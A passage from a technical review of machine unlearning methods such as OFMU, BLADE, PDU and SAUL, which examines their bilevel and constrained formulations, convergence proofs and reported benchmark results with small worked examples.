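where cos is the cosine similarity of the two gradients and β is a positive number. The first term rewards the model for predicting the forget set badly. The second penalizes weights at which the gradients point the same way, because raising ℓ there also raises r. The upper level minimizes r among the maximizers of Φ, but Φ has none if ℓ has no upper bound, as with gradient ascent.

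Maximizing Φ fully before every update would also be too expensive. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri therefore replace the lower level with the condition ∇Φ = 0 and turn that condition into a penalty:

P(θ) = r(θ) + ρ‖∇Φ(θ)‖²

The weight ρ starts at 0.3 and grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 at each outer iteration. It has to grow because a squared penalty generally enforces its condition exactly only as its weight goes to infinity, as in the earlier θ² example. *Exact-Penalty Prox-Linear Methods for Bilevel Optimization with ℓ₁ Lower-Level Gradient Penalty* (2026) leaves the gradient norm unsquared so that a finite weight can be enough. But it assumes that a zero gradient is equivalent to lower-level optimality, and OFMU cannot make that assumption.

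Each outer iteration begins with T steps of gradient ascent on Φ, usually five. One descent step on P follows, starting from where the ascent ended. Its direction depends on

∇P = ∇r + 2ρH∇Φ

where H is the Hessian of Φ. For a model with seven billion weights, H has about 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store. But the step needs only the product of H with the vector ∇Φ, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in that direction. Automatic differentiation can compute this rate without forming H, by a method that Pearlmutter published in 1994. For an ordinary loss, it costs about as much as one more gradient.

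Φ's cosine term, however, contains gradients, so ∇Φ involves second derivatives and H∇Φ involves third derivatives. The paper's complexity analysis doesn't count this extra work. If the code avoids it by treating the cosine as a constant, the cosine term has no effect on training. The measured running times are also surprisingly low. On TOFU, an OFMU step with T = 5 took 2.85 times as long as a gradient-ascent step, and one with T = 10 took 4.22 times as long. The five extra ascent steps therefore took only as long as 1.4 ordinary gradient-ascent steps, although each extra step needs the gradients of both losses.

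### The untouched model as a solution

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri acknowledge that their method may find a minimum or a saddle point of Φ instead of a maximum, and rely on the ascent loop to favour maxima. They don't discuss a model that fits all its data exactly. Such a model has a forget gradient of zero, as the first section noted, and the lowest possible retain loss. Without the similarity term, the untouched model therefore minimizes both parts of P, and so minimizes P for every ρ.

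A small example, which isn't in the paper, shows how this happens. A model with weights a and b outputs a for the retain example, whose correct answer is 1, and a + b for the forget example, whose correct answer is 2. With squared errors as the losses,

r = (a − 1)² and ℓ = (a + b − 2)²

The original model has a = b = 1 and fits both examples. Each entry of ∇ℓ is 2(a + b − 2), so ‖∇ℓ‖² is 8ℓ. With β = 0, the penalized objective is

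P = r + 8ρℓ

This is the ordinary training loss on both examples, with extra weight on the one the model should forget. The original model is its only minimizer. Retraining from a = b = 0 on the retain example alone would give a = 1 and b = 0, which fits that example and gets the other wrong. P is 8ρ for the retrained model, so a larger ρ penalizes it more.

The ascent loop works against this. It cannot move away from an exact fit, where the gradient is zero, but it amplifies any small error on the forget example. With a step size of 0.1, each ascent step multiplies the error a + b − 2 by 1.4, so five steps multiply it by about 5.4. The penalty part of the outer step then shrinks the error. With an outer step size of 0.01, it multiplies the error by 1 − 0.32ρ, which is 0.90 for ρ = 0.3 and 0.04 for ρ = 3. Ignoring the small retain step, a full iteration at ρ = 3 leaves about a fifth of the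 original error. How much the model forgets therefore depends on the step sizes and on when training stops, and minimizing P would undo the forgetting.

Restoring the similarity term doesn't fix the formulation. Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of both gradients, so it is undefined where either is zero, including at an exact fit. In the example, it is 0.71 when the two errors have the same sign and −0.71 when they have opposite signs. Because it is constant on each side of this jump, P has the same formula as before wherever the cosine is defined, and P still approaches its lower bound of 0 as the weights approach the original model. With more examples, the cosine can change quickly near an exact fit, and its gradient can grow without limit. That might push the weights away from the original model, but it would also make training unstable.

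### How closely language models fit their data

Language models don't fit their pretraining data exactly. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), two models the size of GPT-2 finished pretraining with losses of 2.90 and 2.99, which correspond to a typical probability of about 0.05 for each correct token. *SHARE* (2026) reports a perplexity of 5.26 on evaluation text for a partly trained model with 14 billion parameters, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.19 for each correct token.

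Such models also could not memorize everything. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-family models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the SHARE model could store 50 billion bits, or 0.08 bits for each of the 630 billion tokens planned for its training.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset, by contrast, can fit the data closely. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) reports that after Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on TOFU, it gave the answers in both the forget set and the retain set an average probability of about 0.93. A model trained without the forget set gave the forget set's answers only 0.17. OFMU's TOFU experiments use the same kind of fine-tuned model, so they start fairly close to an exact fit.

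With the text loss, the penalty also favours remembering, even without an exact fit. Suppose there are two possible tokens and the model gives the correct one probability p. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap between their scores has size 1 − p, so the penalty is ρ(1 − p)², which is about 140 times larger at p = 0.17 than at p = 0.93. In a deep network the gradient also depends on the other layers, so the penalty may behave differently, but nothing in the formula favours forgetting.

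### The convergence claims

The first lemma in *OFMU* is that if r and Φ are smooth and bounded below, any point the minimizers of P converge to as ρ goes to infinity satisfies ∇Φ = 0. In the two-weight example, the minimizers converge to the original model, where ∇Φ = 0.

According to the second lemma, T steps of ascent bring Φ to within an amount proportional to 1/T of its maximum if Φ is convex and its gradient varies smoothly. But a convex function over unrestricted weights has no maximum unless it is constant. The proof uses an inequality for concave functions. Replacing "convex" with "concave" would repair the lemma but make it useless here, because Φ never falls below −β, and a concave function that is bounded below over unrestricted weights must be constant.

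In the convex case, the main convergence result bounds the gap between P and its minimum after K outer iterations by a term of order 1/K + K/T². This bound relies on the second lemma. The proof also assumes that the ascent loop moves the weights by a distance that shrinks as 1/T, but more ascent steps usually move them further.

For nonconvex losses, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri assume a bounded retain gradient, a bounded Hessian of Φ and unbiased gradient estimates with variance σ². They conclude that the smallest expected value of ‖∇P‖² over the run is at most on the order of 1/K + 1/T + σ². However, the last line of their proof has another term, 2G², where G is the bound on the retain gradient. This term doesn't shrink with more steps, so the proof doesn't show that ∇P approaches zero, even without noise. The proof also adds up the decreases in P from the outer steps without accounting for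 increases during the ascent loop, and its bound contains ρ², which the schedule increases at every iteration.

### Results on language models

On TOFU with 20 authors to forget, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report these averages over five runs:

| Method | Forget quality, 7B model | Utility, 7B model | Forget quality, 1B model | Utility, 1B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 4 × 10⁻²⁵ | 0.64 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.60 |
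| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| GradDiff | 2 × 10⁻²²⁹ | 0.58 | 1 × 10⁻²³⁹ | 0.50 |
| NPO | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| SimNPO | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹⁸ | 0.60 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰³ | 0.54 |
| RMU | 7 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.03 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.59 |
| OFMU | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

OFMU kept nearly all of the model's utility and matched or beat every other unlearning method on forget quality. With 10 authors to forget, its forget quality was only 0.14 on the larger model, compared with 0.09 for NPO, and 0.15 on the smaller model, compared with 0.14 for NPO.

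The baselines look weak. In BLUR's tests on a model about the size of the smaller one, SimNPO's forget quality with 20 authors to forget was 0.005, not 10⁻²⁰³, and BLUR's was 0.91. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri didn't test BLUR, and *BLADE* compares its method with BLUR but not with OFMU. With two authors to forget, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, where OFMU scored 0.44. By November 2026, *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) was reporting 0.97 to 1.00 on all three TOFU tasks. Small differences in forget quality mean little, since *Revisiting the Past* (2025) found the measure so sensitive that it moved those results to an appendix.

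OFMU's ablation, which removes one component at a time, is also hard to interpret. With 10 authors, forget quality was 0.38 for the full method, 0.36 without the similarity term and 0.33 without the penalty. But the full method scored only 0.14 in the main results, on the same task and model. This unexplained gap is several times larger than the effect of removing either component.

On WMDP, OFMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy to 27.2% in biosecurity and 29.6% in cybersecurity, slightly below RMU's 28.7% and 31.7%. After OFMU, the model scored 74.6% on MMLU, but other papers report about 58% for the original Zephyr-7B. The OFMU paper refers to a subset of MMLU, which may explain the difference.

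### Results on images

The vision experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. When the task was to forget one class, OFMU misclassified 81.5% of that class and kept 86.9% accuracy on test images. Influence unlearning, which estimates how each example affected the weights, did better on both measures, misclassifying 89.3% of the class and keeping 90.6% test accuracy. OFMU did better against a membership inference attack, which classified 59.8% of the forgotten images as unseen, compared with 55.2% for influence unlearning.

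In a second task, the model had to forget a random tenth of the training images. OFMU misclassified 7.7% of them, close to the retrained model's 6.8%, which Asif and Mohammadi Amiri count as a success. But OFMU also misclassified 7.75% of the images it was supposed to keep, while the retrained model misclassified none. The nearly equal error rates on the two sets look like general damage instead of forgetting.

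The CIFAR-100 results include an implausible baseline. The retrained model supposedly classified 94.7% of the randomly chosen forget images correctly without having been trained on them, but only 72.8% of its own training images.

On CIFAR-10, more ascent steps increased forgetting, but less so at ρ = 1 than at 0.1 or 0.5. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri recommend a small or moderate ρ for this reason. The recommendation agrees with the two-weight example, where a large penalty undoes the ascent, but it conflicts with a theory that requires ρ to go to infinity. Their schedule starts at 0.3 and passes 1 within three outer iterations.

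### Adding a condition on curvature

*To Solve Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Lower Levels, We Need Second-Order Stationarity* proposes a stricter substitute for lower-level optimality. Besides a zero gradient, it requires that the lower-level loss not curve downward in any direction. Its example is a general bilevel problem:

minimize (x − 2)² + y² over x, where y minimizes ¼y⁴ − ½xy²

For positive x, the lower-level loss has minima at y = √x and y = −√x and a local maximum at y = 0. The true solutions have x = 1.5 and an upper-level loss of 1.75. A method that accepts any stationary point can instead choose x = 2 and y = 0, where the upper-level loss is 0. This false solution achieves a lower upper-level loss because its y does not minimize the lower-level loss, and the curvature condition rules it out.

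The paper's algorithm, PROBE, runs gradient descent on the lower level until the gradient is small, then adds a little random noise to y. If y is at a saddle point or a maximum, further descent usually lowers the loss noticeably. If the loss barely falls, PROBE accepts y and updates x using the hypergradient. Before computing the hypergradient, it adds a small number μ to the curvature because the lower-level Hessian may not be invertible.

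After T updates of x, PROBE's error measure falls in proportion to T^(−2/5), with high probability. The theorem assumes exact gradients and that every saddle point has a direction of downward curvature. It also requires the number of lower-level steps at update t to grow as t^(8/5). Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 100,000 updates of x and more than 10¹² lower-level steps in total.

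In the main experiment, PROBE learned to weight high-quality and low-quality responses for fine-tuning a three-billion-parameter Llama model. It updated x 100 times, with 200 lower-level steps per update. Two of the four comparison methods, PBGD and GALET, failed to converge at the upper level. The other two, MEHA and SUN-DSBO-SE, converged more slowly than PROBE. Of 64 points where PROBE added noise, 61 had downward curvature, and the numerical results for the other three were unclear.

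Replacing the noisy descent with ordinary gradient descent gave a worse upper-level loss, which the paper attributes to saddle points. But the lower-level loss was better without the noise, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that saddle points caused the worse upper-level loss.

Ruling out saddle points still leaves local minima that are not global. Economists know this difficulty from contract design, where the lower level is a worker's choice of effort. Bai, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs*, discuss an example by the economist Mirrlees:

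minimize (x − 2)² + (y − 1)² over x, where y minimizes −x e^(−(y+1)²) − e^(−(y−1)²)

The best y is near 1 when x is below 1 and near −1 when x is above 1. The solution is x = 1 and y ≈ 0.957, with an upper-level loss of about 1. This solution isn't a stationary point of the problem obtained by replacing the lower level with its zero-gradient condition. The curvature condition doesn't help, because at x = 2 the lower level still has a local minimum at y ≈ 0.894, and accepting that point would give an upper-level loss of about 0.01. Bai and colleagues instead restrict the search to a region around the solution where the stationary points are true minimizers, here x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 0.5. Choosing that region requires knowing roughly where the solution is.

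Adding the curvature condition to OFMU would correctly rule out the original model in the two-weight example, which has forgotten nothing, because the forget loss curves upward there. But every stationary point of that loss is a minimum, so no model would satisfy both the stationarity and curvature conditions, and the stricter formulation would have no solution.

With the text loss, even that protection can fail once the conditions have a tolerance. PROBE's definition allows a slope of up to ε and a downward curvature of up to √(κε), where κ limits how quickly the curvature can change. In the two-token case, κ is about 0.096. A model that gives the forget answer probability 0.99 has a slope of 0.01 and a downward curvature of 0.0099. For ε = 0.01, the definition allows a curvature of up to 0.031, so this model satisfies it despite having unlearned almost nothing.

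## BLADE: usefulness first, forgetting second

*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, August 2026) reverses BLUR's order by training for usefulness in an inner loop and for forgetting in an outer loop, with a budget that the retain loss should not exceed. The forget loss can reach its minimum, and if the budget is loose enough, some models keep the retain loss strictly below it. These two properties make BLADE's problem better posed than BLUR's or OFMU's, but neither comes from the order of the goals.

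### The algorithm

BLADE freezes the original weights and trains LoRA adapters, pairs of small matrices whose product adds a correction to each large weight matrix. In a model with seven billion parameters, only about 0.2% as many numbers change. Write f for the forget loss, r for the retain loss and ε for the budget. Each round has three parts:

1. Take K steps of gradient descent on r to repair earlier damage. The experiments use K = 3.
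2. Take one step to reduce f + λ(r − ε) + (ρ/2) max(0, r − ε)², measuring r on a fresh batch.
3. If r is above ε, raise the multiplier λ by ρ(r − ε). Otherwise lower it by αρ(ε − r).

The loss in the second part is an augmented Lagrangian, which combines a multiplier λ with a squared penalty for breaking the constraint. λ starts at 1. With ρ and α both set to 0.1, exceeding the budget by 0.5 raises λ by 0.05, while staying 0.5 below it lowers λ by only 0.005. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues chose this asymmetry to stop the retain loss from repeatedly exceeding the budget and recovering.

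The term λ(r − ε) pushes the retain loss r down even when r is already below the budget ε. BLADE says that the model is never penalized for a retain loss below the budget, but this is true only of the squared penalty. With λ = 1 and r within the budget, the outer step follows ∇f + ∇r, exactly as in a weighted sum with equal weights.

The slow decay also makes the effective budget stricter when batches are noisy, because the multiplier λ holds steady only if the shortfalls add up to ten times the excesses. If half the batches exceed the budget by 0.1, the other half must be 1.0 below it on average, which puts the mean retain loss 0.45 below the budget. The published update has no floor at zero, so if r stays 1.0 below the budget, λ reaches zero after 100 rounds and then turns negative. From then on, a higher retain loss lowers the outer loss.

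### A forget loss that stops

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If the model gives token v the probability p(v), the entropy is H = −Σ p(v) log p(v). It is zero when the model is certain and log V when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. BLADE's clamped-entropy loss is the average over forget-set tokens of

max(0, τ log V − H)

with τ = 0.7. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so log V is about 10.37 and the threshold is about 7.26, the entropy of an even choice among roughly 1,420 tokens. A position with entropy 2 contributes 5.26 to the sum. A position with entropy 8 contributes nothing and has zero gradient, so training stops pushing on it.

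Unlike the NPO loss, this loss can reach its lower bound at finite weights. Setting a model's last layer to zero makes every token equally likely, which puts every position above the threshold. The positions stay above it when the weights change slightly, so a region of weights minimizes the loss. However, BLADE's adapters don't change the last layer, so it is less certain that they can reach this region. The adapters limit the rank of each correction but not its size, so they don't confine the weights to a bounded set.

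If some model in the region also meets the budget, it solves the budgeted problem, because no model can have a forget loss below zero. There will then usually be many solutions, and the problem includes no criterion for choosing among them. BLADE's multiplier term favours those with a lower retain loss, but that preference comes from the algorithm.

The loss still requires more forgetting than retraining would produce, because it calls for high uncertainty after every word, even within common phrases. BLADE sometimes answers forget questions with strings that aren't language. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues defend this for sensitive material, where an obvious non-answer may be safer than a plausible false answer.

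### The budget

Setting the budget above the lowest attainable retain loss satisfies Slater's condition, which the exact value-function constraint does not. This removes one known obstacle to a finite multiplier but does not guarantee one, because language-model losses are not convex.

BLADE sets ε by averaging the retain loss over one inner loop at the start and multiplying by a constant. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues say this avoids manual calibration across benchmarks, but they use a constant of 0.85 for TOFU and 3.2 for MUSE and KnowUndo. With a constant of 3.2, the budget is loose and the original model satisfies it easily. If the average loss is 0.5, the budget is 1.6, so the typical probability of a correct token can fall from 0.61 to 0.20.

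With a factor of 0.85, the original model normally starts outside the budget, and this setting doesn't guarantee that any model can meet it. Suppose the lowest attainable retain loss is 0.05 above ε. The multiplier λ then rises by at least 0.005 every round. In an unlimited run it would go to infinity, and forgetting would count for less and less against the retain loss. But the TOFU runs with two or ten authors to forget last at most 250 rounds. In that time, a gap of 0.05 raises λ only from 1 to 2.25, so the result would resemble an ordinary weighted sum.

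The budget may have little influence on the final model. On MUSE's Harry Potter books, varying the budget factor from 0.75 to 3.2 changed BLADE's combined score by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count this as robustness, but more than quadrupling the budget should have made a clear difference if the budget determined the trade-off.

### What three repair steps accomplish

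The bilevel problem in *BLADE* first asks for weights that minimize the retain loss, and then requires those same weights to keep the retain loss within the budget. Taken literally, this makes the budget redundant. If ε is at or above the minimum, every lower-level solution already meets it, and if ε is below the minimum, none does. The algorithm is closer to solving a different problem, with one level and no argmin:

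minimize f(θ) subject to r(θ) ≤ ε

Three repair steps are far too few to minimize the retain loss. The inner learning rate is 0.0002, and BLADE clips gradients to length 1. If the clipping applies to the repair steps, three of them move the weights by at most 0.0006 in total. With a retain gradient of length 1, they lower the retain loss by about 0.0006. When an outer step leaves the retain loss above twice the budget, BLADE adds up to nine more repair steps, which is still very few.

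*BLADE* describes the inner loop as the faster one because its learning rate is higher. But the outer loop uses Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight and can move each one by about the full learning rate. With 14 million trainable weights and a learning rate of 0.00003, an outer step can cover a distance of about 0.11, nearly 200 times as far as the three repair steps. The repair steps are therefore unlikely to undo much of the damage from an outer step, although distance is only a rough guide to the effect on the loss, and Adam's steps shrink when gradients keep changing direction.

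In ablations, removing the inner loop lowered the combined score on the Harry Potter books only slightly, from 0.823 to 0.819. On MUSE's news articles, three repair steps worked better than none at eight budgets, but six steps gave no further gain.

### PDU

PDU (primal-dual unlearning) has a similar budget but no inner loop. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) sets the budget at (1 + α) times the original model's retain loss, with α > 0, so the original model satisfies it strictly unless its loss is already zero. After a warm-up with a fixed multiplier, PDU alternates between a step on the weights and a step on the multiplier, which it keeps at or above zero. Once the multiplier reaches zero, the retain loss has no influence until it exceeds the budget again. Entesari and colleagues consider this an advantage, because lowering the retain loss below its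 original value, which BLADE's TOFU budget requires, could overfit the retain set.

PDU's forget loss is the squared gap between the highest output score and the average score, averaged over tokens. It reaches zero only when all scores are equal. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, even a gap of 1 caps every token's probability at about 0.000085. *BLADE* calls this loss unbounded, but it lacks only an upper bound and still has a minimum at zero. The relevant difference is that PDU keeps flattening the scores until the output is uniform, while BLADE stops earlier.

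*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) also uses an augmented Lagrangian, but its first stage maximizes the loss on the forget set while requiring the loss on less related retain data to equal its original value. If the forget loss can grow without limit, a solution exists only if the constraint bounds it. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues note that this method has so far been applied only to vision models.

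### Results

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues combine their measures of forgetting and usefulness into a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. They tested on TOFU, MUSE and KnowUndo, a benchmark for removing copyrighted and private material. The scores below are averages over five runs, except for the retrained models, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Task | Retrained model | BLUR–NPO | PDU | BLADE |
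| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TOFU, 1B model, 2 authors | 65.5 | 41.7 | 69.0 | 80.8 |
| TOFU, 1B model, 10 authors | 67.6 | 54.1 | 74.0 | 80.0 |
| TOFU, 1B model, 20 authors | 67.7 | 15.4 | 79.7 | 80.3 |
| TOFU, 3B model, 10 authors | 69.8 | 41.2 | 84.3 | 84.2 |
| TOFU, 3B model, 20 authors | 69.8 | 50.2 | 85.7 | 83.6 |
| MUSE, Harry Potter | 73.9 | 74.2 | 60.0 | 81.8 |
| MUSE, news | 66.0 | 47.8 | 57.7 | 54.4 |
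| KnowUndo, copyright | 46.8 | – | 44.2 | 47.7 |
| KnowUndo, privacy | 54.4 | – | 54.6 | 60.5 |

BLADE did best on most tasks. PDU won on the news articles and on the larger TOFU model with 20 authors to forget. On that same model, the two nearly tied with 10 authors, and BLADE led by 84.6 to 74.2 with two.

The combined score rewards a model for forgetting more than retraining would achieve. BLADE beats the retrained model on this score everywhere except on the news articles, mostly because it assigns lower probability to the forgotten answers or reproduces less of the forgotten text. On KnowUndo's privacy task, for example, the original model's answers overlapped with the private text by 66.5%. BLADE reduced this overlap by 81%, to about 13%, while a retrained model's overlap was 37.8%.

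Such excess can reveal that a model has unlearned something. On the smaller TOFU model, BLADE's privacy leakage was 88.4, 50.5 and 56.5 with 2, 10 and 20 authors to forget. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues interpret any positive value as no leakage, but all three values fall outside the MUSE standard of −5 to 5, as BLUR's did on the news articles. Of the BLADE and PDU results, only PDU's 4.9 with 10 authors was within that range.

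The comparison with BLUR is also doubtful, because BLUR scored much lower here than in its own paper with the same learning rate and β. Its utility with 20 authors to forget was 0.09 instead of 0.55, and its retain-set knowledge on the news articles was 27.4 instead of 46.7.

On MUSE's news articles, PDU's combined score fell to 0.5 when the forget set grew to four times its original size, and to about 2 after two unlearning requests in a row. BLADE's score stayed between 52.3 and 55.2 in both tests, the second of which continued through four requests. These tests compared only the two methods, and BLADE's adapters may explain much of the difference. On the Harry Potter books, training all the weights instead of adapters cut BLADE's retain-set knowledge from 65.8 to 30.6.

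Neither method removed the data beyond recovery. After one pass of further training on TOFU's forget set, BLADE's combined score fell by an average of 69% and PDU's by 61%.

### Does the order matter?

Reisizadeh and colleagues rejected putting usefulness first but gave no results. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues argue for it. They say that if forgetting is in the inner loop, the model takes several destructive steps with nothing to oppose them, and a single constrained outer step can't reliably repair the damage.

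That argument about nested loops applies to OFMU, which takes about five forgetting steps before each combined step, but not to BLUR, which has no inner loop and combines both gradients in every step. OFMU's reported utility stayed high despite its inner loop.

The main evidence for the argument is an ablation on the Harry Potter books, with a single random seed. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 100:

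| Version of BLADE | Knowledge, forget set | Verbatim, forget set | Knowledge, retain set | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 11.0 | 0.0 | 65.8 | 82.3 |
| No repair steps | 7.2 | 0.0 | 63.1 | 81.9 |
| Forgetting in the inner loop | 37.2 | 64.3 | 65.1 | 50.6 |
| Entropy without the clamp | 16.1 | 0.3 | 60.4 | 78.0 |
| No multiplier or penalty | 0.0 | 0.2 | 9.2 | 23.3 |
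| NPO loss | 45.7 | 99.7 | 66.2 | 0.9 |
| PDU's forget loss | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Swapping the loops badly weakened forgetting but left retain-set knowledge almost unchanged, contrary to the argument that it would irreparably damage usefulness. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues explain that the multiplier diverged and suppressed forgetting. But the multiplier enforces the retain budget, so usefulness still had priority after the swap. If the loops kept their own optimizers, the swap also moved forgetting from Adam to the much smaller inner steps, so the ablation changed more than the order of the loops. Changing the forget loss had a larger effect than the swap.

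Once each goal has a tolerance, the order matters less, because both orders can produce the same trade-offs if the developer chooses the limits accordingly. Suppose the forget loss is θ² and the retain loss is (θ − 1)². Strict priority for forgetting gives θ = 0, and strict priority for usefulness gives θ = 1. But minimizing the forget loss with a limit of 0.25 on the retain loss gives θ = 0.5, and so does minimizing the retain loss with a limit of 0.25 on the forget loss. The order still determines which loss the developer has to set a limit for.

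*SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) minimizes the retain loss subject to a constraint on forgetting, which requires the ordinary text loss on the forget set to be at least a chosen threshold. If the text loss can grow without limit, some model can always exceed the threshold, so this formulation can also satisfy Slater's condition. Once the model has forgotten enough, the constraint's multiplier can fall to zero, which switches off the forgetting update. A developer who knew roughly what loss a retrained model would have on the forget set could use that value as the threshold.

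When the models had to forget two TOFU authors, a GPT-based judge gave SAUL a usefulness score of 72.8 and found almost no forgotten facts in its answers. BLUR scored 71.4 but still revealed the facts in 36% of cases, and PDU scored 66.2 and revealed them in 8%. On WMDP, SAUL and BLUR were about equally good at forgetting and had nearly identical MMLU scores, 54.2% and 54.0%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the order either, because SAUL also uses separate optimizer states for the two goals and updates that make both losses less sensitive to small weight changes. Without those updates, its TOFU usefulness score fell to 66.0.

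*How Hard Can It Be?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of order alone. At each step, its HAMU-Q method requires a minimum increase in the forget set's text loss, then maximizes performance on the retain set. HAMU-U requires a minimum improvement on the retain set, then maximizes forgetting. Both methods use the same losses, kind of update and limit on step length.

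They tested the two methods on CIFAR-10 images with a range of minimum requirements. For each run, they compared the improvement in retain loss with the number of passes through the data needed to reach a fixed level of forgetting. The best trade-offs of the two methods overlapped.

On a TOFU-based task with a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, HAMU-Q improved on both goals, while HAMU-U slightly worsened the retain loss it was supposed to improve. Chen, Niu and colleagues attribute the worsening to the straight-line approximation of the losses within each step. With a smaller learning rate, HAMU-U met its requirement.

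They also derive a condition under which no order can help. Suppose a developer asks for at least half the largest increase in forget-set loss that one step can give. If the gradients of the ordinary text loss on the forget and retain sets have a cosine similarity above about 0.87, every step that meets the request makes the retain loss worse, to a first approximation. Similar data make this more likely. MUSE's news articles are an obvious candidate, since both sets come from BBC news and *BLADE* measured a word-frequency similarity of 0.957 between them, compared with 0.391 for the Harry Potter books.

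## Unlearning in models that can fit all their data

The methods so far all optimize a forget loss, which can take a model past the point that retraining would reach. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) uses no forget loss. It studies models that interpolate, meaning they fit every training example exactly. A model with more parameters than its data can determine can often do this with many different parameter values. The lower level of the paper's method minimizes the retain loss, and the upper level picks the simplest of the minimizers.

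### When the original model already qualifies

Earlier theory often defined the unlearned model as any minimizer of the retain loss. This definition works if there is only one minimizer. But an interpolating model fits all its training examples, including the retained ones, so it minimizes the retain loss before any unlearning.

Two data points are enough to show the problem. Suppose a model has weights θ = (a, b) and outputs θ · x for an input x. The retain set is the input (1, 0) with label 1, and the forget set is the input (0, 1) with label 3. Training on both with squared error gives θ = (1, 3). The output on the retain point is a, so every model with weights (1, b) has zero retain loss. A developer could therefore satisfy the definition by returning the original model, which still outputs 3 on the forget point.

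Block and colleagues therefore add an upper level:

minimize R(θ) subject to θ ∈ argmin r

Here R measures the model's complexity. If R is the squared norm a² + b², the solution is (1, 0), which outputs 0 on the forgotten point. Retraining from zero weights gives the same model, because training on the retained point changes only a.

This problem always has a solution, while those in BLUR and OFMU can lack one. Since the original model fits the retained data exactly, argmin r isn't empty, and the squared norm always has a minimum on a nonempty closed set. For linear models the minimizer is also unique. Neural networks can have several minimizers, but some of these ties are harmless. For example, if a network outputs uv and its target is 4, the smallest weights (u, v) are (2, 2) and (−2, −2), which give the same output.

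All the forgetting comes from R, so R must not depend on the forget set. If R is the distance from the original weights, a natural choice for changing the model as little as possible, the solution is the original model. Block and colleagues therefore claim that their solution reflects only the retained data "for suitable R".

Stability is a bigger problem. Suppose the retain set also contains the input (0, δ) with label 3δ, a scaled-down copy of the forgotten point. For any δ above zero, an exact fit requires b = 3, so the solution jumps from (1, 0) back to the original model. Yet with δ = 0.01, the model (1, 0) has a squared error of only 0.0009 on the extra point. The point would also barely affect ordinary retraining from zero, because gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 would need about 35,000 steps to move b halfway to 3.

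*Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) instead defines its ideal unlearned model as the minimizer of the retain loss plus a regularization term. This objective is a weighted sum of the two levels. If the regularization term is λ(a² + b²) with λ = 0.01, the faint copy moves b only from 0 to 0.03. The solution is more stable than that of the bilevel problem, but it no longer fits the retained data exactly, since a falls from 1 to 0.99.

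### Why loss gradients stop working

An example's loss depends on the weights only through the model's output, so by the chain rule its gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output times the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. For squared error, that derivative is twice the error, which is zero when the model fits the example exactly. An interpolating model therefore has a zero loss gradient on every training example, whether the example is to be retained or forgotten.

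Block and colleagues generalize this to a theorem about any unlearning update that adds to the original weights a combination of the loss gradients there, possibly rescaled by matrices, plus random noise. If the original model interpolates its data, these gradients are zero, so the update is only noise. In the example, mean-zero noise leaves the average answer on the forgotten point at 3 and disturbs the retained answer as much as the forgotten one.

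If a model instead minimizes the total loss without interpolating, the gradients of the retained and forgotten examples sum to zero, but each group's gradient can be large. Removing the forgotten examples then leaves a gradient that gives a useful direction for updating the model. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) also assumes interpolation in its theory, and likewise distinguishes gradients that vanish for each example from large gradients that cancel.

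The theorem applies only at an exact fit. Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, found that existing unlearning methods benefited from extra parameters in practice. Real training stops a little short of an exact fit, and gradient ascent can amplify the remaining error, as in the two-weight example for OFMU, but the direction in which it moves the model is arbitrary. In the two-point example, ascent from b = 2.99 lowers the answer on the forgotten point towards the retrained model's 0 and eventually past it, while ascent from b = 3.01 raises the answer, so it never reaches 0.

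Changing the labels also restores the gradient. *MUSO* (Yang, 2025) proves that relabeling specific data can achieve exact unlearning in overparameterized linear models. If the forgotten point's label changes from 3 to 0, its error becomes 3 and gradient descent moves the model from (1, 3) to (1, 0). It is difficult to find the right label, which is the answer a retrained model would give.

### Gradients of the outputs

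The gradient of the output itself doesn't vanish at an exact fit. It describes how the model's answer would change if the weights moved. For a small change Δ to the original weights θ*,

f(θ* + Δ, x) ≈ f(θ*, x) + ∇f(θ*, x) · Δ

where f(θ, x) is now the model's output, not the forget loss. To keep the answer on a retained input x, Δ should be perpendicular to ∇f(θ*, x). Block and colleagues impose this condition for every retained input in place of the exact constraint:

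minimize R(θ* + Δ) + R̂(Δ) over Δ, subject to ∇f(θ*, x) · Δ = 0 for every retained x

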